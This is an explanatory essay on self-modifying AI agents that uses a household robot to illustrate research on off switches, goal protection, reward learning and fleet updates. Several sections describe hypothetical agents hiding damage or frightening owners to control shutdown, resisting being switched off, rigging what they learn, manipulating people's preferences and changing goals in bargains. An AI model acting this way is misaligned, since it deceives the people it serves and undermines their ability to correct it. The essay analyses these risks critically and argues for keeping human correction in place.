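Soares and colleagues argue against penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking its off switch. They think this would only give the agent a reason to look for a form of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They object to building anything that runs such a search, even if the designers expect it to find nothing.

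Designers could also make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has something to learn from people. This can fix some errors, but not a mistake in how the agent decides what the right goal is. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction and must learn what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. If people then tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them, it would resist, because it would expect the drugs to satisfy them more.

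### What a shutdown should be worth

Soares and colleagues also study the smaller problem of making an agent accept an off switch. They give the agent one utility function for normal work and another that rewards it for shutting down after someone presses the switch. The difficulty is deciding how large that reward should be.

Suppose the cleaning robot expects 10 units of utility if it keeps working, and there is a 50% chance that its owner will press the button. It could hide some damage from the owner. That would cost 1 unit of work but lower the chance of a shutdown to 10%. The two options are worth:

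- leaving the damage in view: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c
- hiding it: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c

Hiding the damage is worth more if c is below 7.75. A large reward creates the opposite problem, because the robot could gain by frightening its owner into pressing the button. If doing so carried a penalty of 1 unit and had a 90% chance of success, it would be worthwhile for c above 10.25. Tricks with smaller penalties would narrow the safe range further, until only c = 10 remained. At that value, shutting down is worth exactly as much as carrying on, so the robot gains nothing by influencing its owner either way.

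An indifferent robot has no reason to obstruct the button, but it has no reason to repair it either. If a cable came loose, the robot could leave it loose, which would fail the third requirement above. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all their requirements, even for this small problem.

The problem barely arises for simple robots. A maker can easily fit a robot vacuum cleaner with an off switch, and the robot will not plan to stop anyone from using it. Soares and colleagues expect trouble only from agents capable enough to consider disabling the switch or manipulating the people near it. But a robot that can rewrite its own planning code might gain these abilities after its maker has tested it.

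### Learning what people value

Letting a robot learn its goals gradually from the family it works for seems better than having to get them right at the start, but the robot acts on its present values while it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warns that this gives an agent plenty of opportunity to influence what it learns. For example, a robot that already values a spotless house might ask the tidiest member of the family how clean the rooms should be.

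Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent has reason to go further and modify itself to stop learning if learning would replace its utility function. It may also remove the part of itself that explores, because trying things at random usually lowers the utility it expects.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion about curiosity in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe curiosity as a rule of thumb for finding useful information, though humans also value it for its own sake. An AI that didn't might delete the impulse and explicitly calculate what is worth finding out instead. A robot whose maker gave it curiosity so that it would keep learning could therefore remove that curiosity.

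Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against expecting a sufficiently intelligent AI to notice and repair flaws in its goals. It would correct false beliefs, because almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate predictions, but it would have no similar reason to correct a strange goal. If an AI values cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will observe that this preference leads to more giant cheesecakes, which it counts as a success.

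Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to revise its values using the values it already has, as people do, though its starting preferences may be much less familiar than human ones. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, but people who think about their lives don't usually decide to spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics.

The comparison shows only that reflection will not automatically lead an AI to the goals its makers intended, which is a narrower claim than the one they draw from it. Whether a particular AI's starting preferences are alien is a separate question that depends on how people trained it. The comparison also does not rule out an AI that already gives some weight to its makers' judgement and so has its own reason to accept their corrections.

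### Small errors that grow

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that they never make a bad decision. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops that assumption and considers an agent whose choice may fall short of the best available one by up to ε in expected discounted utility.

For the cleaning robot, let ε be 0.1, which is the value of one clean room today. Now suppose that on day 1 it considers a change to its software that will make it stop cleaning for good on day 100. By then, all the cleaning still to come would be worth 16. Seen from day 1, it is worth only

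16 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0997

This is less than 0.1, so a robot with such a small margin of error might accept the change. It would be no worse at choosing today's actions than a robot that misses one room, but in just over three months it would be useless.

More generally, the loss at step t can be as large as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The first term grows exponentially, because a loss far in the future hardly affects the agent's decision. The second term is the most any agent in the model could lose. If the robot discounted the future less, with γ at 0.99, the same one-room error could end its cleaning after about 22 months instead. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may use discounting only to make calculations manageable. The robot's owner presumably cares about a clean house on day 100 as much as on day 1.

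Other imperfections don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also study agents that always choose what they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or too much impatience. Being able to self-modify doesn't increase their worst-case loss, since they never choose a successor they consider worse. The loss can still be large. If the cleaning robot's utility function is wrong by up to 0.1 a day, it could lose as much as 2 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 4 out of a possible 16.

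These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. In a real home, someone would probably notice by day 101 that the floors were dirty and restore the old software. An imperfect robot therefore needs people who can correct it, so its resistance to correction would be more dangerous than a perfect robot's.

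### Precise tools and poor self-knowledge

The philosopher Peter Suber had raised a similar worry, without mathematics, in *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002). He observes that an intelligent machine could edit its own code with perfect precision long before it understood what the edits would do. It could easily work out how to enlarge its memory, but to tell funnier jokes it would have to experiment, and experimenting on its own code would be about as risky as experimental brain surgery. A misplaced bracket could leave the machine unable to notice the damage or undo it.

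Suber also describes how a machine's goals could drift through "desire surfing". The machine changes its code in pursuit of one desire and acquires a different one as a side effect. It then changes its code to pursue the new desire, and so on. Each step makes sense to the machine at the time, but it may end up with desires that it would once have found abhorrent. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues would avoid this by foreseeing every side effect, which a machine with the poor self-knowledge that Suber expects could not do.

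Self-modification could also help a machine reform. Suber borrows a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt between wanting something and wanting to want it. An alcoholic may want a drink and also want to be free of that craving. For people, getting rid of a craving takes months of effort. A machine that knew which lines of code produced its craving could delete them. But it would do so only if its wish to reform was already stronger than the craving. Otherwise, it might delete its guilt instead.

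Most of the essay is about whether people may stop a machine from harming itself. Suber assumes a future machine that is a person in every morally relevant way, and finds the question difficult. Such a machine would have more freedom to lose than a human does, but also more ways to ruin itself by accident. Restoring it from a backup doesn't settle the matter, because the altered machine may be content with its new desires and object to being restored.

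A household robot is a much simpler case. Suber says that these worries about a machine's freedom don't apply to machines that aren't persons, and that people may limit any machine to prevent harm to others. If a machine is flying an aeroplane, its passengers can reasonably insist that it doesn't experiment on its own mind. The easiest way to ensure this is to make it unable to modify itself. If the job requires some self-modification, Suber's other suggestions seem practical for robots too. A machine could make a change that expires after a set time, or experiment only when it has no important work and can't hurt anyone.

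### The case for letting goals change

Some researchers think that a machine with permanently fixed goals isn't truly autonomous. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes weak autonomy, which is the ability to choose how to reach goals that come from outside, from strong autonomy, which includes setting and revising one's own goals and values. Yamada's design for a strongly autonomous machine has three layers:

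1. Core functions perceive the world, store memories, describe situations and move the body.
2. An evaluation function combines perception and memory to choose an action.
3. A self-modification function can rebuild the other two layers, including the standards by which the machine evaluates its actions.

Yamada argues that reinforcement learning lacks the third layer, because designers usually define the reward. The practical argument for adding it is that social norms and values change, and a machine may need to do more than adjust a few parameters to keep up. Yamada proposes this design but has not built or tested such a machine.

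In *Self-Programming*, Nivel and Thórisson proposed a more detailed design for a machine that would rebuild its own motivations, goals and behaviour as its internal structure changed. Their example is a Mars rover whose camera picks up an alien waving its tentacles. An ordinary rover would continue its mission until engineers on Earth noticed the alien and sent new software. Their rover would ideally recognise that something important had happened and write itself a new mission. In their software, Ikon Flux, goals and plans are code that other code can create or rewrite.

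The rover example supports flexible sub-goals, since the rover is too far away to wait for instructions, but it is a weaker argument for flexible final goals. Nivel and Thórisson start their machine with some hand-written drives and knowledge, and they want higher-level goals to guide how it rewrites itself. For an explorer, they suggest success at discovering interesting facts. Investigating the alien would serve that goal better than the original mission did, so the rover's final goal would not have to change.

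Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) set a higher standard for autonomy in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*. They argue that if a designer fully specifies a machine, its goals belong to the designer, however well it adapts. Living things are autonomous because their own activity builds and maintains them. A machine could be autonomous in this sense only if designers created the conditions for it to form itself, so the ability to edit its utility function would not be enough.

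They also describe how people acquire new goals, which looks very different from Omohundro's picture. Someone puts down a page, looks idly around the desk, hears a car horn and glances out of the window. The person sees that the garden needs work and goes out to do it, without ever calculating whether gardening serves the goal of reading. New goals often arise in such gaps between tasks, when people are open to distraction. This limits the argument for goal protection, which applies to agents that treat every change of goal as a decision and judge it by their current goal. However, the example is mild, since the person had already meant to do some gardening at some point.

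In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig more directly challenges the common argument that an intelligent machine could not rationally change its final goal because doing so would work against that goal. He argues that this view relies on a doubtful idea of what goals are, and that a general AI might well revise its final goal as its understanding of the world developed. His claim is about what is possible in principle, and he does not suggest that anyone can build such an AI today.

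Much of the disagreement depends on whether a goal has a fixed meaning. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a utility function assigns a number to every possible history in advance, so the agent has nothing to interpret. Ordinary goals are vaguer. A robot that is supposed to keep the house tidy may at first clear away a tower of bricks, then learn that children build towers over several days and start leaving the bricks in place. It is hard to say whether the robot has changed its goal or understood it better. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig from a computer scientist's perspective, also discusses this gap between a fixed quantity that a machine can measure and the more abstract goal it represents.

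### Desirable to the robot or to people?

Even if goal revision is part of real autonomy, people may not want a robot to have that much autonomy. A "desirable" change can mean one that scores well by the robot's current utility function or one that is good for the people the robot affects. A change can meet either standard without meeting the other.

| Change to a realistic cleaning robot | By the robot's current goal | For the household |
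|---|---|---|
| It plans the same route in less time | Better | Better |
| It gives itself a perfect score every day | Worse | Worse |
| Its maker corrects a mistaken goal | Worse | Better |
| It stops learning from further corrections | Better | Worse |

The robot's own judgement is enough in the first two rows, but in the last two, a more capable robot would make the problem worse because it would be better at keeping the mistaken goal. A robot's approval of its new goal is not evidence that the change was desirable. The hedonistic robot gives itself the top score even after it has stopped cleaning, and Suber's desire-surfing machine is content at every stage.

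The case for letting a household robot choose its own sub-goals is much stronger than the case for letting it choose its final goals. A robot that couldn't decide to open the dishwasher before loading it would be of little use, and one that decides to practise with drawers may learn something helpful. Some sub-goals could be harmful, so the robot should check with someone before pursuing an unfamiliar one that affects other people, their property or their animals. Nobody has shown that a household would benefit from a robot that could replace its final goal by itself. The strongest reason to want this is that people's values change, but those people are usually in the house and can tell the robot.

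The tower of bricks case is harder to classify. A robot that learns what "tidy" means to a family will change its behaviour gradually, and there may be no clear point at which it adopts a new goal. It would help if the robot reported such changes in plain terms, such as by telling the family that it now leaves unfinished towers alone. The family could then say whether that was what they meant.

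## Change through people, other robots and outside software

A family that tells its robot to leave unfinished towers alone changes the robot without editing its software. The robot helped cause this change by choosing to report the towers. Such indirect self-modification can happen in four main ways.

| Route | What goes in | What changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Corrections and stated preferences | The policy, or the robot's estimate of what people want | The robot's conduct affects which lessons it gets |
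| Outside software | Recordings of the robot's attempts | Weights or control software | The outside program changes or mixes up its data |
| Other robots | Their experience, skills or policies | Usually a policy that all of them share | One error reaches every robot |
| Bargaining | Other agents' conditions for cooperating | Possibly the final goal | The robot's owner may lose from the deal |

A robot can cause such changes without planning them. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an article from an online collection on AI alignment, points out that a system optimising for a goal can also change its own internal properties, even if it has no model of how they affect the goal. A more capable system could do this deliberately by influencing the people who have the authority to change it.

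### A pupil that affects its own lessons

People teach robots mainly by correcting their movements and by saying what they want. Corrections change the robot's policy, as in RECAP, and stated preferences change its estimate of what the household values. People can correct only what they see, so a robot that clears the table when nobody is in the room will get few corrections on how it handles cups.

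Even well-meant corrections can make a robot perform worse. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes experiments in which experts watched two-armed robots made by AgiBot and took over when the robots needed help. The researchers then trained the policy on these corrections and tested each version 120 times on two other robots of the same model.

| Task | Before corrections | After correcting one robot | After correcting eight robots |
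|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 0.8% | 59.2% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 1.7% | 80.0% |

Correcting a single robot helped with the flowers and the T-shirt but almost eliminated success on the other two tasks. The researchers suggest that training may have fitted the policy too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. More corrections did not always help. With 16 robots, success at assembling the stool fell back to 63.3%, perhaps because people could not monitor so many robots well.

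A household robot also learns from a few people in one place, which may do little harm if it never works anywhere else. The tests used other robots, so they did not measure how well the corrected robot performed at its own table.

### Asking only about easy chores

A robot can also misjudge what its owner wants even when the owner answers honestly. Suppose a robot can clear tables and clean the bathroom. Each morning it offers to do one of these chores, and the owner says yes or no. The owner wants the table cleared on 60% of mornings and the bathroom cleaned on 90%. The robot succeeds at 95% of tables but only 30% of bathrooms. Its maker has told it to offer only chores it does well, to avoid annoying people.

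The robot estimates how often the owner wants a chore by the formula

(yes answers + 1) / (questions + 2)

which gives 50% for a chore it has never asked about.

| Questions asked | Estimate for the table | Estimate for the bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| 20 about the table | 13/22 = 59% | 1/2 = 50% |
| 200 about the table | 121/202 = 60% | 1/2 = 50% |
| 10 about each | 7/12 = 58% | 10/12 = 83% |

After 20 questions about the table, the robot concludes that the owner cares more about the table than the bathroom. Another 180 questions only make it more confident. Its estimate for the table is accurate, but it never collects the answers that would correct its ranking. It also gets no practice at cleaning bathrooms, so it stays bad at that chore and the rule keeps excluding it.

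Reinforcement learning could produce the same habit without such a rule. If the robot scores a point whenever the owner accepts an offer and likes the result, offering to clear the table earns 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 points on average, while offering to clean the bathroom earns 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27.

One remedy is to pick some of the questions at random. If one question in ten is about a randomly chosen chore, about 10 of the first 200 questions will concern the bathroom. About nine of those 10 answers will be yes, which is enough to correct the ranking.

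### Goals that depend on whom the robot asks

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn their goal from people while already trying to achieve it. One simulated agent had to learn whether it should become a banker or a doctor. It earned 10 points for reaching money if the right goal was banking, or 1 point for reaching a stethoscope if the right goal was medicine, and it lost 0.1 points for each step. The agent could find out which goal was right by asking a parent, and until then it treated both as equally likely.

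In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent valued its options like this:

- asking the nearer parent, then fetching the stethoscope: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7
- asking nobody and going to the money: ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9

The agent went straight to the money, which scored −0.1 under the correct goal. It had learned in training what would happen if it asked, so it gained by not asking.

In another test, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the agent walked to the mother, who was further away. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this *riggable*, because the agent's behaviour affects which goal it can expect to learn. A process is unriggable if the average

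Σ_h P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Here h is a possible history, P(h | π) is its probability under that policy, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions that the agent considers possible after that history. When the parents disagree, asking the mother always gives the banker's reward function and asking the father always gives the doctor's, so the average depends on what the agent does.

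Meeting this condition does not prevent every kind of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that reverses this goal, so that it scores by losing. The agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the average stays the same. But it will press the button, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

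Armstrong and colleagues propose having the agent learn what people would have told it if it had not influenced them. In their simulations, agents that did this avoided the mistakes above. For a household robot, however, it is hard to define what an owner would have said if the robot had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An owner who wants to correct a robot later must therefore accept some risk that the robot will influence those corrections.

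### Making people easier to please

A robot can win more approval by doing better work or by changing what people want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they later receive. This can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by making collisions rarer, which is what its designers wanted. But a news recommender that makes its readers' tastes more predictable has made its task easier without getting better at it.

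An algorithm may be able to gain from such a change without learning to do so. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out when algorithms do learn this. In one, a program predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict on the next round. Programs that learned by ordinary gradient descent passed the test by guessing close to zero.

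The researchers then added *population-based training*, in which many copies learn at once and the software regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This often led to failure, even though the scoring rule for individual predictions had not changed. Copies that guessed high got easier numbers later, so they tended to score better and survive. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made users' interests shift earlier, faster and further.

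A robot's slow loop could have a similar effect. Suppose it keeps whichever version of its software gets the best satisfaction ratings over a month. If one version leads the family to give up on having a clean bathroom, the ratings may rise and the robot may keep that version, even if no version ever considers anything beyond the current chore.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by moving the learning programs between copies of the environment, so that none of them stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated news service.

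In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose judgement should count when a system can change what a person wants. They give each person a reward function R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, and let the system's actions change θ. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, so he rates later ones +100. The total after three is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and each further one adds 100.

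| What the system adds up | Result if Bob starts as a sceptic | Result if Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| His rating at each moment, Σ R_θt | It turns him into a believer | It keeps him one |
| Ratings by his original preferences, Σ R_θ0 | It shows him no conspiracy theories | It keeps him a believer |

The second rule protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic, but it may stop him from ever changing his mind if he starts as a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find problems with all of them. Some encourage influence that people would not want, and others are so cautious that they recommend doing nothing in many situations.

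A household robot could face the same problem with much lower stakes. Suppose it handles plastic cups better than glasses and keeps serving drinks in plastic until the family stops missing the glasses. This would look like a success if judged by the family's current ratings. But a robot that followed only their original wishes would keep serving drinks in glasses even if the family had come to prefer plastic for their own reasons.

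*Optimisation in manipulating humans* explores a way to detect whether a system has manipulated people. It probably has if slightly different starting goals would have made it leave people with very different values. But this test misses a system that turns people into "yes-men" who agree to anything it suggests. Systems with many different goals would benefit from this, so the values people end up with would hardly depend on the starting goal.

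This research consists of theory and simple simulations. It shows how robots could benefit from influencing people, but not how often household robots would do it.

### When the change comes from a server

Training a large policy takes far more computing power than most robots carry. *SOP* (2026) describes a system in which a remote server does this work for AgiBot robots:

1. Each robot runs the current policy and uploads a recording when an attempt ends, including any corrections by a person.
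2. The server mixes new recordings with older human demonstrations. New recordings make up between 20% and 80% of the training data for each task.
3. The server updates the policy and usually delivers it to the robots within seconds or tens of seconds.
4. Each robot switches to the new version between attempts, so its policy never changes halfway through one.

Learning from the robot's own attempts was much more efficient than adding demonstrations. Three hours of this learning raised one policy's success rate from 57% to 80%. In a separate comparison, 80 more hours of human demonstrations raised a similar policy's success rate from 58% to only 61%.

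It isn't obvious whether such a server is part of the robot. Zhou and colleagues count an outside process as part of the system if the robot's learning procedure calls it and it writes to the state the robot keeps. The same rule applies to a language model that edits the robot's code.

| What happens | Does the learning procedure call it? | Does it write a lasting change? | Part of the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
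| The robot sends its dropped cups to a server, which installs a new policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot's learning procedure asks a language model for advice but stores nothing | Yes | No | No |
| The maker decides to send out an update | No | Yes | No |

If the robot instead asks its owner to install a better grip and the owner does so, the change is still indirect self-modification because the robot's request led to it.

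Where the computer is therefore matters less than who calls it and what it can change. A maker should not assume that a robot can't modify itself just because a distant server does the editing. If the maker replaces the language model on that server, the robot may start receiving very different code even though nothing on board has changed. ASPIRE's success, for example, depended heavily on which model wrote its repairs.

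Communication errors can also corrupt what the robot learns. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes how this could happen when a robot's control program crashes and restarts. A command that the server calculated for an earlier camera image may arrive after the restart. If the robot accepts it, it may move as if the scene had not changed, and the recording will pair the new image with the wrong movement. No error message would appear, so the robot would be trained on the false pair. To prevent this, the system labels each message with the identity of the program that requested it and discards late replies.

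### One lesson for the whole fleet

Robots can pool their experience as well as their computing. After the corrections described above, the AgiBot researchers stopped collecting new demonstrations and had the robots learn from one another's attempts:

1. Each robot tries the task. A person marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
2. After a failure, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end.
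3. It searches recent successes from all the robots for the ten passages that match most closely.
4. The shared policy trains more often on those passages, and the new version goes to every robot.

The software measures the distance between a failure and a success as

c = (1/M) Σ_i ‖ z_i − z′_p(i) ‖

Here z_i describes the camera images and joint positions in frame i of the failed attempt, z′_p(i) describes the matching frame of the successful one, and M is the number of frames compared. A small c means that another robot was in a similar situation and then succeeded. A robot about to press a box lid down at an angle can therefore learn from one that straightened the lid in time.

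The hardest task was to put a phone and its accessories into a box and close it. The policy's success rate before this stage was 79.2%.

| Robots sharing experience | Success afterwards |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, sharing experience made the policy worse than it was at the start. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not have collected enough varied successes to match all the ways the policy failed. How the robots shared experience also mattered. When 16 robots trained evenly on all their successes, without matching them to failures, the success rate was 64.2%.

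Each robot spent the same amount of time collecting data, so larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether 96 robots learn more than one robot would from the same number of attempts. But the fleet of 96 recorded 9,834 attempts in one day, and one robot in a household that used thirty cups a day would need almost 11 months to make as many.

Other systems have also had good results. In *SOP*, robots restocking groceries learned with human corrections for three hours:

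| Robots | Final success | Time to reach 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 minutes |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 minutes |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 minutes |

Four robots reached the target 2.4 times as fast as one but used about 65% more robot time in total. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) reports an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks after 16 two-armed robots pooled their attempts and human corrections.

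Sharing is easiest between robots of the same type. According to *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, sharing a whole policy requires similar robots, but robots of different types can share experience if they can interpret it. They can also share part of a network, with a separate output section for each type. In the OpenBot-Fleet project, 72 wheeled robots in different homes pooled camera images to train a model that recognises floors, and the model worked better in homes that were not in its training data.

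### How errors travel

A shared policy spreads mistakes as easily as improvements. Suppose an update makes a robot break one extra cup in every thousand it handles. A household that uses thirty cups a day would lose about one more cup a month and might not notice. Across 10,000 such homes, the update would break 300 extra cups a day. If the robots reported breakages reliably, the maker would see the pattern quickly, but every household would already have the fault.

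Averages can also hide how an update affects people with unusual needs. If an update helps in 99% of homes but makes the robot less careful around toddlers in the other 1%, the fleet's average score will probably rise. Conditions varied even among identical AgiBot robots doing the same task. During the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts, while two others failed in most of theirs.

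Shared memories carry similar risks. If one robot learns from its memories that skipping a safety check saves time, a common library could spread this form of misevolution to robots that would never have learned it themselves. Other robots could check whether a lesson applies in their own homes if the library also included the experience behind it.

Pooling feedback from many families might reduce a robot's incentive to influence its own, since most of the feedback that shapes the policy would come from other families. This resembles moving learning programs between environments. But robots with the same policy may influence all their families in the same way, which would still raise their combined ratings.

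### Changing goals to win trust

In bargaining, a robot might have reason to change the final goal that it would otherwise protect. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that this can happen when other agents can see what the agent values. They identify three conditions that will probably hold in most such cases:

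- The agent expects the change to leave it better off by its present utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first example is a promise. Suppose an agent would gain 10 units if Alice helped it, and it promises her a reward that would reduce that gain by 3. Once Alice has helped, the agent would do better to keep the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so the agent gets nothing.

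The agent could visibly change its utility function to include a penalty of 5 units for breaking its promise. It would then lose 3 units by paying Alice and 5 by cheating her. Alice could therefore trust the agent and help it, so changing its values would be worthwhile even by its original utility function, under which it would end up with 10 − 3 = 7 units.

An agent can also change its goals to get a better deal. In another of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. An agent that has made itself prefer getting nothing to accepting less than $80 may get $80, because the other agent would rather take $20 than nothing. But if both agents have made this change, neither gets anything.

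Suppose two ordinary bargainers would split the money equally, and a fraction p of the agents are hard bargainers. On average, a hard bargainer gets 80(1 − p) dollars and an ordinary one gets 50(1 − p) + 20p. These amounts are equal at p = 0.6, so an agent earns more by becoming a hard bargainer only while fewer than 60% of the others are hard bargainers.

The *orthogonality thesis* in their title is the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues argue that a more intelligent agent would understand bargaining better and so might change its goals in different ways than a less intelligent one would. They accept that intelligence and goals could vary independently in some environments. For example, an agent far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its goals for anyone.

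### How goals can erode, one bargain at a time

A series of sensible bargains can leave an agent with goals it would never have agreed to at the start. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that values only paperclips and makes an alliance with one that values only thumbtacks. To make the alliance trustworthy, each agrees to value both equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

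By then, the first agent also values thumbtacks. It may decide that giving up paperclips is worthwhile because avoiding a war would produce so many thumbtacks. It has approved each change by the values it held at the time, but it now wants to get rid of paperclips.

The agent could have prevented this by accepting only changes that were also good by its original utility function. But other agents would trust it less if it could still reject an agreement because of its original goal. Fierce competition could make the erosion worse. Miller and colleagues expect that agents' goals would become almost the same if agents could survive only by devoting ever more of their goals to influencing one another.

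This argument has limits. Faking a change of goals sacrifices less than making one, so an agent that could fake it would serve its old goals best by doing so. It might also arrange to switch back later. Other agents would expect this and demand evidence, and a real change brings no benefit if nobody believes it. A reputation for honesty may sometimes make changing goals unnecessary. But Miller and colleagues note that an agent that can easily change its goals to regain trust has less reason to protect its reputation.

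The argument relies on examples and game theory rather than an experiment with robots. Household robots seem to have much simpler options. If two robots from different companies need the same lift, their makers can agree on a rule for taking turns. A robot that instead began to give weight to the other company's deliveries might make its own household wait longer, even if the two robots cooperated better.

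### Who starts it, who understands it and who can undo it

A robot's influence on people is sometimes welcome. For example, a robot should tell its owner about a cracked knee joint, even though this influences what the owner wants it to do next. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values naturally change and that only some of these changes are legitimate. On this view, AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

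People's satisfaction afterwards is not enough to tell which kind of change has occurred. Carroll and colleagues show that a system's influence on a person can seem desirable when the same numbers are explained with a different story. How the change came about therefore matters. For a household robot, it seems useful to ask who started the change, whether the people it affects understand it, and whether they can refuse or reverse it.

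| Change | Who starts it | Do people understand it? | Can they refuse or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner shows the robot how to hold a mug | The owner | Yes | Yes |
| The robot explains a new grip and asks to use it | The robot | Probably | Yes |
| A policy from the whole fleet arrives overnight | The maker | Rarely | Only if the maker allows it |
| The robot stops offering to clean the bathroom, and the family stops expecting it | The robot, perhaps unintentionally | No | Not until they notice |
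| The robot changes its goal to win another agent's trust | The robot | The household may not know | Only by breaking the commitment |

Who started a change often matters less than the other two questions. Knowing the answer helps when something goes wrong, but a change that the robot starts can be acceptable, such as when it reports a loose camera and asks for a repair.

To make a reasonable decision, people need to know what the robot will do differently and whether the change makes its job easier, but they don't need to understand the weights of a neural network. An owner would have enough information to object if the robot said "I have stopped offering to clean the bathroom because I usually do it badly", but not if it said only "I have updated your preferences".

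Owners are free to refuse an update only if the robot continues to work properly afterwards. If it becomes slow or unhelpful until they accept, they are being pressured. A maker can reverse an update by restoring an earlier policy on one robot, but the family's recordings may already have influenced a policy running in thousands of other homes. People should therefore be able to refuse to share recordings before training begins, and those who refuse should still receive basic safety updates.

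When a robot changes its goals to secure a bargain, the other agent trusts the commitment because the robot cannot easily abandon it, but the owner needs to be able to reverse a bad change. In a home, the owner's ability to correct the robot should come first, even if the robot gets worse deals as a result. The owner or maker can make any necessary promises on the robot's behalf.

Consent also means less if the robot has already influenced the people who give it. A family that has learned to expect little may approve a robot that does little. Keeping a dated record of what the family said it wanted when the robot arrived, and showing it to them occasionally, can reduce this problem. The record should not bind them, since people can have good reasons to change their minds. If they now want less than before, they can consider why before the robot treats the new answer as settled.

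## Testing a change before the robot keeps it

A robot needs a way to test a change before making it permanent. Suppose the robot that clears tables has worked out a new grasp for wet glasses, and its family is happy for it to switch. The new grasp may still drop more glasses than the old one, and learning it may have damaged an unrelated skill, such as stopping when a child reaches across the table.

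Nguyen and colleagues organise the possible safeguards into five layers, with the cheaper and more general checks first. The new grasp would pass through them like this:

1. A *trust region* limits how far one update can move the robot from its previous state, so that people can notice and reverse a mistake. The limit can tighten when the robot is uncertain. If someone has just replaced the gripper, the robot's world model still describes the old hand, so the robot should correct its grasp only slightly and check again after a few attempts.
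2. The robot tries the grasp in a physics simulator or a learned world model before it touches a real glass.
3. A test confirms that the robot has not become worse at any skill on a protected list, such as stopping on contact. Nguyen and colleagues call this requirement *monotonicity*.
4. Another check compares the change with what people want. A grasp may succeed more often because it takes twice as long, and the family may not want that.
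5. People can pause all learning, restore an earlier version and lock some components against any change. This layer surrounds the other four, and it still works after the robot has adopted the grasp.

Only some of this exists in working robots.

| Layer | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Limit on size | In use. One method kept a Unitree G1 humanoid's exploration within safe limits while it learned to climb stairs |
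| Simulation or world model | In use, but only as reliable as the model |
| Protected safety skills | A proposal. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that explicitly enforces it |
| People's intentions | Robots can learn preferences, but using these to approve each update is mostly a proposal |
| Human control | Stopping and restoring are common. Automatic enforcement of safety rules on updates is a proposal |

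The last of these might work like ShieldAgent, a program that turns written safety policies into formal rules and checks another agent's actions against them. In tests, it caught about 90% of violations. A robot version would also need to check proposed updates, and a miss rate of one in ten would be too high for a machine that carries hot coffee.

### Checking for a lost safety skill

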